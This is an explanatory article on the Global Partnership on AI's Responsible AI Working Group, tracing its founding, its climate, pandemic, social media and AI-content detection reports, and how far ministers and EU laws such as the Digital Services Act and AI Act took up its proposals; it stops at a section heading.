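# The GPAI Responsible AI Working Group: its influence on member governments and the criticisms of its impact

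## The working group and its route to governments, 2018–2020

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI). Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020. In July 2024, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, it joined forces with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Between those dates, the Responsible AI Working Group (the working group) was one of several GPAI expert groups. It wrote reports on subjects including climate, social media, AI-generated content and public-sector algorithms, and addressed many of its proposals to governments. How much those governments did with the proposals depended partly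 on the process for getting them from the experts to ministers.

### From a panel to a partnership

The plan began on 7 June 2018, when Canada and France issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) shortly before a summit of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies. The statement called for an international study group of government experts, scientists, business people and civil society that "must be able to work independently". By December the group was named the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Washington think tank Brookings' retrospective *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) traces its design to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. The Prime Minister of Canada published a mandate for the panel to carry out analysis to "guide AI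 policy development" and write reports "at the request of its members".

The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019) shows that Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, each a year later than Brookings states. In May 2019 the two governments were still planning to launch the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence at that year's G7 summit in Biarritz, France. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had by then expressed interest, and the United States was the only G7 country missing. A draft founding text, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), listed shared values and called for a review of the panel within three years of its launch. In August, *Nature* published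 *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), which urged the founders to shield the panel from undue influence.

The United States accepted common principles on AI but objected to the new body. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) reported in *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence* that the country signed up that same May to the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. White House officials feared that the panel would damage American technology companies, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), although the panel could not bind governments or regulate firms. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs, warned that an American refusal would help China.

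A year later the Trump administration made O's argument itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press in May 2020 that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" against civil liberties. The Daily Excelsior carried the interview in *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. The United States held the G7 presidency that year, and *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), a Wall Street Journal op-ed that the White House reposted, presented the launch of GPAI as an opportunity for that presidency.

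American membership also changed the body. According to Brookings, the "panel" became a "partnership" because the administration did not want it associated with the IPCC and climate change. The United States also backed the OECD as host and suggested its AI Principles as GPAI's foundation. The fifteen founders adopted both in their statement of 15 June 2020, published by the French Foreign Ministry as *Déclaration commune des membres fondateurs du Partenariat mondial sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2020). They described GPAI's own contribution as scientific and technical work connecting theory and practice, and credited the OECD with international leadership on AI policy. GPAI's brief was therefore narrower than that of the 2018 panel, which was meant to guide policy. Experts and governments later disagreed about how narrow it was.

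### Who did what

The Ministerial Council, made up of ministers or their deputies from every member, set GPAI's direction and took the final decisions. Below it, a Steering Committee turned that direction into work plans. In 2021 the committee had five government representatives and six from outside government (GPAI, 2021). The 100 to 150 experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG), which had working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They worked six to eight hours a month without pay.

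Separate staffs served the two halves of this structure. The Secretariat, at the OECD in Paris, worked for the ministers and the Steering Committee. The experts had their own Expert Support Centres, called Centres of Expertise until 2022. One was CEIMIA in Montreal and another was at Inria, the French national institute for digital research, in Paris. A third followed later in Tokyo. CEIMIA handled responsible AI and data governance, according to GPAI's description of its structure. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), as revised by the Council in Tokyo that November, kept the Secretariat out of any "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The Secretariat was in regular contact with governments, but it therefore had no part in writing the reports that the experts wanted governments to read.

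The working group's full name was the Working Group on the Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI. Its mandate was to foster all three in line with the UN Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) reported 30 members in 17 countries. Fourteen had a technical background and sixteen came from the social sciences and humanities. Nearly two thirds worked in universities and only 7% in the public sector. The founding governments had designated most of the members and UNESCO had recommended others, but all served as individuals.

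Canada and France also chose the first co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila institute in Montreal, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University in Paris. By the time GPAI published its *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022), Catherine Régis, a law professor at the University of Montréal, had replaced Bengio and the group had grown to 64 experts. Amir Banifatemi of the XPRIZE foundation and Francesca Rossi of IBM Research were the last co-chairs before the merger, according to GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI*.

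In 2020 the working group had two projects. One was a survey of others' existing work on responsible AI. The other belonged to a subgroup on AI and the COVID-19 pandemic, which reported to the working group and merged into it in February 2022. The archive in the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* shows that the group took on more projects after 2020.

| Project | Years with reports |
|---|---|
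| Survey of responsible AI initiatives | 2020 |
| Pandemic response, later pandemic resilience | 2020, 2022–2024 |
| Responsible AI strategy for the environment | 2021–2024 |
| Social media governance | 2021–2024 |
| Drug discovery for the public good | 2022 |
| Detection mechanisms for AI-generated content | 2023 |
| Diversity and gender equality in AI | 2023–2024 |
| Scaling responsible AI solutions | 2023–2024 |
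| Algorithmic transparency in the public sector (with the data governance group) | 2024 |
| Digital ecosystems that empower communities | 2024 |

### One report from proposal to publication

The survey is the best case to follow because the group kept a dated record of it. Members settled on the project at their second meeting, on 25 August 2020, to find out where the gaps were before choosing subjects of their own. In *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*, Bengio and Chatila (2020) invited bids by 20 September, and nine came in. On 28 September, a committee of nine volunteers from the group chose The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance, which left eight weeks for the work.

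The group saw a first draft on 27 October and discussed it in early November, in three sessions scheduled for different time zones. Its committee debated the final recommendations on 2 and 12 November, and the full group heard a near-final version on the 16th. The Future Society delivered the text to CEIMIA on the 23rd, in time for GPAI's first summit in Montreal in December. Members and authors left more than 400 comments on the shared drafts. No minister or national delegation had to approve anything at any stage.

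The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020) catalogued 214 initiatives, from ethical guidelines to applied projects, and examined 30 of them closely. It assessed whether each of the 30 could help GPAI meet its aims, fitted the OECD AI Principles, and would work in other countries and sectors, as well as whom it represented. It made nine recommendations in four areas. The working group singled out setting priorities, strengthening governance, and inclusion as especially pertinent, but left out the fourth area, impact. In that area, The Future Society had found that many initiatives had no clear measure of progress or path to an effect, and had proposed a common measurement system for GPAI governments. The group therefore began its work without the tool most likely to show later whether any government had used its work, though the omission does not prove that the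 experts were indifferent to results.

The report did influence the working group itself, which decided to set up all five of the recommended committees, on social media, education, drug discovery, climate and governance. After talks with the Steering Committee and the Council, which brought governments into the process, the group gave priority in 2021 to the climate and social media projects and took drug discovery forward with the pandemic subgroup, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021). Education and the general committee on governance did not become projects that year.

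The Terms of Reference of 2022 describe the same division of power in general form. Governments had the most control at the start, when the Executive Council, the working-level version of the Council, approved each year's projects. They could later comment on drafts, but they could not veto the final report. The experts who led a project had to approve its report unanimously, the working group's experts bore sole responsibility for it, and the MEG reviewed it before it went to the Council. Under these terms, the Ministerial Council "welcomes and discusses" the working groups' output. It could issue its own recommendations based on a report "when appropriate", but no rule required it to, and none required members to reply to a report or carry it out. GPAI membership created no legal obligations.

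The working group's 2020 report begins with a notice that it reflects "the personal opinions of GPAI experts" and not necessarily the views of their employers, GPAI, the OECD or any member. The OECD notes in its archive that neither GPAI's members nor the OECD's had approved the reports. At the IPCC, the climate panel that inspired GPAI, governments approve the summary of each assessment line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown afterwards. GPAI's experts could write without negotiating every sentence with fifteen delegations, but they had only persuasion to rely on. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, written after two years of work, reads like an appeal, calling it "vital" that members turn the research into "practical action".

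### Four grades of evidence

Because members didn't have to respond to reports, the evidence of uptake (a citation, an adopted measure or a funded project) is scattered and varies widely in strength. It falls into four grades, which can all be illustrated with one invented example: a GPAI report proposes that every hospital publish a register of the algorithms it uses to rank patients.

The weakest evidence that a government used a proposal is the authors' own claim that it did. For example, their next annual report might say that a member country's health ministry drew on the proposal, while the ministry never mentions it. Such self-reported uptake may be true, since authors know of meetings that outsiders do not, but they also have an interest in appearing useful to the governments that pay for the work.

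A citation in an official document is better evidence of influence. If a ministry cites the report in a footnote to a consultation paper on hospital software, somebody there evidently knew of it. The citation doesn't show that the report changed anyone's mind, because officials also cite reports to support decisions they have already made.

A legal text that matches an earlier proposal is even stronger evidence of influence, provided that rival sources can be ruled out. An example would be a parliament that requires the proposed register two years later, with the same nine items of information in the same unusual order, when no earlier law, OECD paper or campaign had asked for those nine. If rival sources can't be ruled out, the match is weak evidence. Ruling them out is particularly difficult for GPAI because many others worked in the same field. A legislator might have taken a similar idea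 from one of the 214 initiatives listed by The Future Society, and the working group planned from the outset to coordinate closely with the OECD's own experts on trustworthy AI.

Confirmation by officials is the strongest grade of evidence, as when the civil servant who drafted the hospital law tells a parliamentary committee that she took the nine items from the GPAI report. The speaker and setting still matter, since a minister's compliments at a GPAI summit are weaker evidence than a drafter's answer under questioning.

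The four grades will miss some influence. The specialists whom the working group invited onto its climate committee in 2021 included two people from the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and one from the European Commission. Any of them could have taken an idea back to their colleagues without it ever being cited, so a report that stays at the first grade may still have had some effect.

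## The first reports and the ministers' response: Paris 2021, Tokyo 2022 and New Delhi 2023

In November 2021 the working group published its first detailed advice to governments, *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021), which made 48 recommendations for using AI against climate change and limiting the emissions that AI causes. GPAI's ministers could respond to the experts' work at three early meetings, in Paris that same week, in Tokyo a year later and in New Delhi in December 2023.

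### The climate report

Peter Clutton-Brock came from the Centre for AI & Climate, a British organisation he co-founded. The other lead authors, David Rolnick, Priya Donti and Lynn Kaack, came from Climate Change AI, an international non-profit. Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society, led the GPAI committee that oversaw the work.

In their foreword, Chatila and Miailhe argued that governments have to spend public money on developing AI that would reduce emissions because of a market failure. Emitters do not pay the full cost of the damage their greenhouse gases do, so companies earn too little from such AI. They added that money would not be enough without usable data, trained people and industries with a reason to adopt the new tools.

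Many of the recommendations follow from that diagnosis. Clutton-Brock and colleagues wanted data task forces in the sectors that matter most for the climate, and an international catalogue of open climate data, models and software, partly funded by GPAI members. They also recommended choosing research projects to fund for their likely effect on the climate rather than for their technology, and adding AI specialists to governments' climate policy teams.

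Other proposals dealt with AI's harm to the climate. Some applications raise emissions directly, and others do so indirectly, as when AI makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. The hardware and software also have a carbon footprint. The report recommended that governments stop funding applications that run counter to climate goals and, where appropriate, require reporting of AI's life-cycle emissions. It also recommended that they buy AI and computing services only from companies with a net-zero target that covers their supply chains.

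Most of the 48 recommendations are too general for their influence to be traced. A government that trains its staff in AI or opens up more data may be following the report, or it may be doing what it had already planned. The catalogue and the purchasing rule are specific enough that a matching policy would be some evidence of influence. Chatila and Miailhe also conceded that the document was "not a delivery plan" and left the details to later work.

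### Praise, and one funded project

A preliminary version of the report was first presented for discussion on 8 November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, according to the OECD's *A responsible AI strategy for climate action*. Nigel Topping and Gonzalo Muñoz, the UN's High Level Champions for the conference, called the report "a shining example of the collaboration we need" in the launch announcement, Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021). A British government speaker who had attended the Paris meeting later commended its "clear recommendations" in a speech published as the UK Government's *International collaboration on AI and data governance*. These endorsements, like citations, are weak evidence of influence.

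The best evidence of uptake concerns the data catalogue. In their annual report for 2022, GPAI's experts announced "significant funding" from the United Kingdom to develop a data catalogue for net zero. They also said they were carrying out one of the climate report's recommendations by building a "Net Zero Data Space" with the British business and energy department. The two appear to be one project, since CEIMIA's *Building a net zero data space for AI applications* lists the catalogue among its core outputs, alongside research into users' needs and standard labels to make datasets easier to find.

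CEIMIA's partner in the project was the Centre for AI & Climate, Clutton-Brock's own organisation, so the link between the recommendation and the project is unusually direct, and there is little reason to look for another source of the idea. But the detailed accounts all come from bodies with a stake in the project's success. GPAI's experts didn't say how much funding Britain gave, and the scheme moved slowly. In November 2023, GPAI's *Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment*, a workshop report, still treated the data space as a concept to explore. The record therefore supports the claim that Britain funded early work on one recommendation, though that claim is self-reported. It doesn't show that the catalogue became the shared international resource that the authors had proposed.

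Other claims about the climate project are weaker. The experts' annual report mentioned a partnership with the French city of Toulouse on sustainable transport, which had not yet produced its demonstration. It also stated that several member countries "have committed to fund projects". In the working group's report of the same month, GPAI wrote only that several members had "expressed high interest" in supporting such efforts. Neither document named the countries, so the more cautious version is safer to believe.

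The climate report recommended innovation centres to bring AI and climate-related industries together, and the British government later funded a virtual centre of excellence on AI for decarbonisation. *AI for Decarbonisation* (Williams, Hugonin and Day, 2023) places that centre within the country's Net Zero Strategy, which the government published in October 2021, a few weeks before the GPAI report. The policy may have come from the strategy instead, so its resemblance to the report's recommendation is poor evidence of GPAI's influence.

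The OECD took up part of the agenda. Clutton-Brock and colleagues had asked for common methods of measuring AI's effects on the climate, and in 2022 the working group and an OECD expert group produced a joint report on the subject. It distinguished between the direct effects of computing equipment, from manufacture to disposal, and the indirect effects of what people use AI for. It also identified five gaps in measurement, including the lack of common standards and the difficulty of separating AI from other computing. The OECD did use the group's work, though it was already a close partner of GPAI and the result was another report.

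### Biodiversity, medicines and pandemics

The group's 2022 report on biodiversity found that most existing AI applications help conservationists do familiar tasks on a larger scale, such as identifying species in camera-trap photographs. The experts argued that this would not be enough unless biodiversity also became a higher political priority. AI might help with this by making the financial interests behind policy more visible, or by helping communities manage their land. The experts planned to circulate a draft before COP15, the UN biodiversity conference held in Montreal that December.

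The drug-discovery project focused on medicines that the public needs but companies have too little commercial reason to develop. Bengio and Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korean university KAIST, led it. Their team advised governments to fund academic research on AI for such drugs, help turn prototypes into industrial tools, and offer financial incentives where companies would not pay for clinical trials. It also proposed that an international non-profit organisation coordinate the effort. In 2022, the team took these proposals to public bodies, health organisations and investors. It found wide concern about drug-resistant infections, but governments had only an introductory knowledge of what AI could do. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) no longer listed the project among its work on global health.

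The pandemic project first catalogued AI initiatives against COVID-19, then set out to combine several epidemic models in one tool. The software would adjust the models to the available data and estimate the effects of measures such as border controls, home isolation and masks, separately and together. The team also planned to add economic effects so that officials could compare the costs of different policies. The project's 2023 report recommended closer ties between modellers and decision-makers, according to GPAI's archive.

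The working group's 2022 report names no government that had adopted any of the biodiversity, drug-discovery or pandemic proposals. It was early to expect results, since the group described a typical project as spending its first year on defining the problem, its second on deeper study and its third on partnerships and practical use. The drug-discovery project, however, ended before the third stage.

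### Paris: speeches without a declaration

Ministers had their first opportunity to respond together to the climate report at the Paris summit of 11 and 12 November 2021, but they appear to have adopted no declaration there. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* begins with Tokyo in 2022, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), called the Tokyo text the first. The OECD's list also has no chair's summary for Paris, although GPAI (2026) issued such a summary after a much later Council meeting.

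The Paris summit consisted of presentations and speeches. According to Digital Watch's *2nd GPAI Summit* (2021), experts were to report on ten subjects at the event, which ministerial delegates attended. Canada handed the chair of the Council to France. François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian industry minister, encouraged the other members to use the experts' recommendations, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). The same news release cited the climate roadmap's appearance at COP26 as a sign of GPAI's momentum.

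President Emmanuel Macron went further, telling the experts that governments were counting on them and that "it will then be up to us to decide on collective rules". He left open which rules governments would decide on and when. In GPAI's report for the summit, the working group had described its climate and social media reports as "a platform for collaboration on practical action" among members in 2022. There was no joint text, so the experts had encouragement from individual politicians but no collective response.

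### Tokyo and New Delhi compared

Ministers from 24 countries and the European Union adopted the first joint text, GPAI's *Ministers' Declaration 2022*, in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. They expressed appreciation for progress under France's leadership, "such as work on data trusts, pandemic response and climate change". Data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it concerns, were a subject for the data governance group. Pandemic response and climate change were subjects for the Responsible AI Working Group. They were also among the priorities the Council had set for the experts, so the praise confirmed the ministers' own choice of subjects as much as it endorsed the experts' findings.

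The second declaration followed on 13 December 2023. Jain (2023), in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, reported that all 29 members agreed to it after a four-hour discussion. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) contains a stronger promise than the Tokyo text but refers even less specifically to the group's work. It does not mention pandemic response, and it mentions climate change only in a paragraph on agriculture, which ministers made a new priority.

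| Question | Tokyo, November 2022 | New Delhi, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text name a report by the working group? | No. It names subjects, and welcomes the annual report of all GPAI's experts | No. It applauds the experts' contributions in general |
| Does it commit members to act on the work? | No. It encourages members to work closely with the experts | Yes, but only on "relevant" work and subject to national priorities |
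| Does it promise money? | No. It welcomes further contributions from members | No |

In Tokyo, ministers also wrote that they "take note" of the experts' recommendations, a neutral diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without approving it. These recommendations concerned trends and topics for GPAI to consider, so with this sentence the ministers were not judging the 48 climate proposals or any other advice about national policy.

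In the New Delhi text, ministers promised to help keep GPAI's work going by "undertaking the adoption of relevant projects", as far as each country's circumstances and priorities allowed. In a later paragraph they undertook to facilitate the adoption of relevant work "wherever feasible". Each government could decide for itself what was relevant, what suited its priorities and what was feasible, so a government that adopted nothing could still claim to have kept its promise. The text set no deadline and required no member to report back, and GPAI membership created no legal obligations.

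"Adoption" also had a narrower meaning within GPAI than a reader of the declaration might assume. Adopting a project meant sponsoring it or taking part in it. In 2022 the experts had asked members to adopt projects by joining a project's steering group, by helping to expand the project and carry it out, or both. A year later, they offered all the new projects for "immediate adoption" because these needed money beyond what Canada and France already provided. Adopting a project therefore did not require a member to change its domestic rules, and a member could put a report's advice into law without adopting the project.

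The shared vocabulary suggests that the experts influenced the ministers' text. They had made adoption their first recommendation to governments in November 2022, and the ministers used the word in their promise thirteen months later. But the ministers offered only general support and named no countries or projects, so their promise could not be checked.

### Did the declarations work as signals?

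A non-binding declaration can still matter. Officials who want to spend time or money on a GPAI project can cite a text their minister has approved, and experts can hold governments to what they have said publicly. The experts tried this in their 2022 annual report, where they quoted Macron's speech just before asking members to adopt projects. Experts can also use a declaration to see which subjects ministers care about, which helps volunteers with only a few hours a month decide what to work on.

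If such signals were strong, the Tokyo praise for climate work should have drawn some people or money to it. The first good test came in September 2023, when GPAI invited members and experts to Montreal to design new projects. Eighty people from 18 countries attended. The organisers had planned two tracks on generative AI and other advanced systems and a third on climate change, but they cancelled the climate track because too few participants were interested. Funding had not broadened much either, and Canada and France still provided the basic budget for projects that November.

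The cancellation suggests government indifference but does not prove it. Experts as well as government representatives chose between the tracks, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released eight days after the Tokyo declaration, had made generative AI the urgent subject of the year. GPAI also kept climate in its plans. The experts listed a new project on AI and climate risks among the workshop's proposals, and the working group's existing climate project continued into 2024. Still, despite the ministers' praise in Tokyo, too few participants chose the climate track, one of three at a meeting held for the ministers' own representatives.

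A direct request had more effect. Members from the United States asked the experts for a quick analysis of generative AI, and in January 2023 the chair of the MEG proposed a special meeting between members and experts, which took place on 15 May. Here a government had told the experts what it needed and why, whereas the Tokyo declaration had praised whole fields of work without identifying a decision that any ministry wanted help with.

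There is less evidence about New Delhi. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, gave the working group some of the visibility that ministers had promised by reporting on its climate and biodiversity work in *Leveraging AI Potential By Ensuring Adoption of Responsible AI*. The group's six projects for 2024 also produced reports. But neither the declaration nor GPAI's archive of those reports identifies a member that adopted one, and the commitment had little time to take effect before GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024.

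## Proposals that met legislation: social media, AI-generated content and public algorithms, 2021–2026

Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led the working group's Social Media Governance project. They took specific proposals to technology companies, national officials and the European Commission while the European Union was writing binding rules for online platforms and for AI. Two of their proposals resemble parts of those rules, which gives the project the strongest claim to influence of any in the working group.

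### An experiment inside the platforms

The first proposal, from 2021, concerned recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts each social media user sees. A recommender learns from clicks, likes and comments, then shows more of what the user responded to. But users can respond only to posts it has shown them, so it partly shapes the behaviour it learns from. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) worried that this loop could lead people towards ever narrower material. Since people share angry or false messages slightly more readily than other messages, the loop might even lead some users towards violent extremism. Theoretical work at Google DeepMind had shown the narrowing effect, but there was very little public data on real users.

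The companies already had a way to test whether their recommenders increased engagement with extremist content. They routinely run A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to two versions of a system and compare what the two groups do. For example, a platform might try one recommender on a million users and another on a different million to see which keeps people online longer. Researchers could use the same test to count how often each group engages with extremist posts. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups would come from the recommender and not from the users' politics or their friends offline. Outsiders can't make this comparison on their own because they can't change the recommender.

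Platforms delete terrorist content as soon as they identify it, which leaves little to measure. Knott and colleagues suggested using stored records of earlier tests, which might include posts that the platform recognised as terrorist only later. Another option was to measure engagement with related material such as hate speech. Outside researchers would design the study with company staff and publish the results as a scientific paper. A published study at Twitter had already compared users of the recommender with a control group who saw posts in reverse chronological order, without disclosing anyone's personal data.

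Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues thought that studying only the harms of recommenders was too narrow. They also pointed out that there is often no neutral feed to use as a baseline. A purely chronological YouTube, for example, would make no sense. Knott and colleagues replied that there is no neutral speed limit either, but officials still need accident figures to choose one. They wanted the public to know whether a company's choice of recommender made any difference to extremism, and didn't propose to make companies legally responsible for what recommenders spread.

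### Twitter's offer and the Christchurch Call

The project first tried to get this study done voluntarily, mainly through the Christchurch Call. New Zealand and France had founded the Call, a group of governments and technology companies, after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. New Zealand's government put the project in touch with Twitter, which informally offered to run the study. Twitter wanted to combine it with a trial of software from OpenMined, an open-source community, that lets outsiders query a company's data without receiving a copy. Those talks lapsed, but at the Call's summit in September 2022, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a larger version of the plan, in which New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined would together develop tools for independent research on the effects of algorithms.

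The project had some influence on governments. In July 2022 the British and New Zealand prime ministers promised in a joint statement to improve the evidence on algorithms and terrorist content through "research pilots". The idea came from a working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a body founded by technology companies. Knott was a member of that group, and its report included his project's study as one of three possible pilots. His team also spoke to officials negotiating the agenda for the prime ministers' meeting, and staff of the British Home Office and the New Zealand prime minister's department commented on drafts of the project's 2022 report. The matching language and named contacts make this better evidence of influence than most. But the account is the project's own, and other members of the GIFCT group, including government and company representatives,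 could have passed the idea on.

None of this obliged a platform to run the study. GIFCT's working group had recommended meetings with individual companies, but by November 2022 Knott and colleagues knew of none planned. Companies sent lawyers and policy staff to the discussions instead of the engineers who ran the tests. Some participants also asked whether accepting a platform's terms of service counted as consent to this kind of research. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2022) reported that Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were not taking part in the new Christchurch Call project. The near-agreement had rested on an informal offer from Twitter, and Elon Musk's purchase of the company was announced just as the 2022 report was going to press. The report conceded that the initiative's future was now uncertain.

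### Access by law: the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms passed in 2022, offered a way around the companies' reluctance. Article 40 allows vetted researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms, which have more than 45 million users in the EU, to study systemic risks. In May 2024, while the Commission was settling the details in a later regulation, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) urged it in *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* to let vetted researchers run their own A/B tests on platforms. They proposed protections similar to those in medical trials for users, including consent and oversight.

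The Commission published a draft later that year. In *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA* (Belli, 2024), a former Twitter employee who had advised the Commission on the project said his favourite part was the explicit mention of A/B tests in recital 12. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's binding articles.) The Commission adopted the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), in July 2025. The mention is now in recital 13, which lists examples of data that researchers can request, "including the results of A/B tests".

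The draft used the same phrase, which Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* quoted at the time. It remained despite unease in the industry. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, warned in its *Feedback on the draft delegated act on data access for researchers* (2024) that a data breach could have very significant consequences, given the range of data the recital listed.

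The recital gives researchers less than the policy brief had requested. It lets them ask for the results of tests that a platform has chosen to run, but doesn't entitle them to design their own. This is closer to the project's earlier idea of working from stored results. Unlike Twitter's offer, however, the regulation gives researchers a procedure that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. A researcher applies to a national regulator, in most cases Ireland's, and must show that the data are necessary and proportionate to the research. A platform may ask for changes, but commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusal.

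Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Time To Deliver* that the whole process could take up to 175 working days, or nearly nine months. They also noted that researchers anywhere in the world can apply if they study risks within the EU. The project's original study, framed around users in New Zealand, would therefore not qualify. The rules entered into force on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, a notice from Bulgaria's communications regulator, the CRC.

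The resemblance is weak evidence of GPAI's influence, although the brief preceded the draft by some months. A/B tests are standard practice in the industry, and Belli had carried out internal audits at Twitter before he advised the Commission. Someone with that background would not have needed a GPAI brief to know that the results were worth requesting. Recital 13 also leaves out the brief's more unusual request, that outsiders run the experiments.

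### A detector as a condition of release

The project's second proposal responded to systems such as ChatGPT. In July 2023, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) called for a legal condition on the release of the most advanced generative models. A developer would first have to demonstrate a tool that reliably detects the model's output, and then make it freely available. Anyone could submit a text and find out whether the model had written all or part of it. The co-authors included Bengio and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley.

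Teachers could use such a tool to check essays, and social media companies could use it to find disinformation campaigns. The paper also argued more generally that a reader who takes a machine's text for a person's is fundamentally misled, and that societies depend on people knowing when they are communicating with other people. Laws that require users to label AI content would not be enough, because dishonest users would ignore them.

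A developer can build a detector in several ways. It can hide a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the model's output for software to find later. It can also keep a private log of everything the model produces and search the log for matches, much as plagiarism software does. Knott and colleagues thought that a log would detect paraphrased text more reliably than a watermark, which paraphrasing can destroy, but they left the choice of method to the developer.

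Their precedent was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. Before the full release, OpenAI and its partners studied how to detect the model's text. Detectors were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions of the model adapted to a particular domain. OpenAI did not repeat this documented process for its later models.

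*Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, October 2023) revised the team's proposal to deal with several objections. As models improve, their output becomes harder to tell from human writing by inspection alone. The team concluded that developers have to build support for detection into their models, and that the law should therefore require them to do so. It expected an arms race with people trying to evade detection, so it wanted the law to require detection that is reliable under current conditions rather than perfect. Its answer for open-source models, which anyone can copy and alter, was weaker. Developers could make compliance a condition of the licence, but state-sponsored groups would ignore it.

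Competition gives companies a reason not to release AI-content detectors unless their rivals do too. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had held back an internal detector for two years, though it was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it supported detection and a rival did not. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

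### From Parliament's vote to Article 50(2)

The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when the project made this proposal. The Commission's original 2021 text required chatbots to identify themselves as AI and users to label deepfakes. Two committees of the European Parliament agreed on a revised version on 11 May 2023, according to *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (Drake and Peets, 2023). The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. In an amendment to recital 60g, it stated that generative models should make clear that AI had produced their content.

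The GPAI report came out in July and cited that vote, so the published version cannot have influenced the vote. Parliament could have seen an earlier draft, but neither of the project's 2023 papers mentions one. The October paper thanks officials in the Commission's digital department for "useful discussions" without giving dates, and names no contact in Parliament. A draft would probably have had to reach Parliament by early May to affect the committees' text.

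The project had a better opportunity after the vote, when Parliament, the Commission and the member governments negotiated the final law. In October 2023 Knott and colleagues asked for Parliament's wording to refer to a workable detection tool, and for the Act's articles, which are binding, to reflect the recital in full. The final Act of 2024 partly did both. Article 50(2) requires AI-generated content to be marked and detectable, and the Act as adopted applied this duty from August 2026.

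| | The project's proposal | Article 50(2) as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers of generative models intended for public use | Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text |
| What they must do | Supply a reliable detector | Mark output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable |
| Proof before release | Required | Not mentioned |
| Free public tool | Required | Not mentioned |
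| Standard | Reliable against current methods of evasion | Effective and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking cost into account |
| Minor editing tools | Outside the rule | Exempt |

The Act therefore requires providers to make their output detectable, but it leaves out the condition in the report's title, that they demonstrate a detector before release. The article also doesn't require a company that marks its output to give the public a detector.

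The principle also had other sources. A 2022 Chinese law already required providers to attach symbols to AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called for watermarking in its 2023 open letter on pausing AI development. An industry coalition was promoting a standard for recording where images and other content come from, and recital 133 of the final Act mentions such methods.

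The most distinctive match is a small one, the inclusion of "logging methods" among the possible techniques in Recital 133. The project had been promoting logs as a neglected alternative to watermarks. But the idea came from a separate group of researchers, who published it in 2023, so legislators could have found it without GPAI's help. Overall, the project plausibly contributed to the final wording, particularly through its discussions with the Commission, but the evidence does not show that Article 50(2) would have been different without it.

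### How the claim grew

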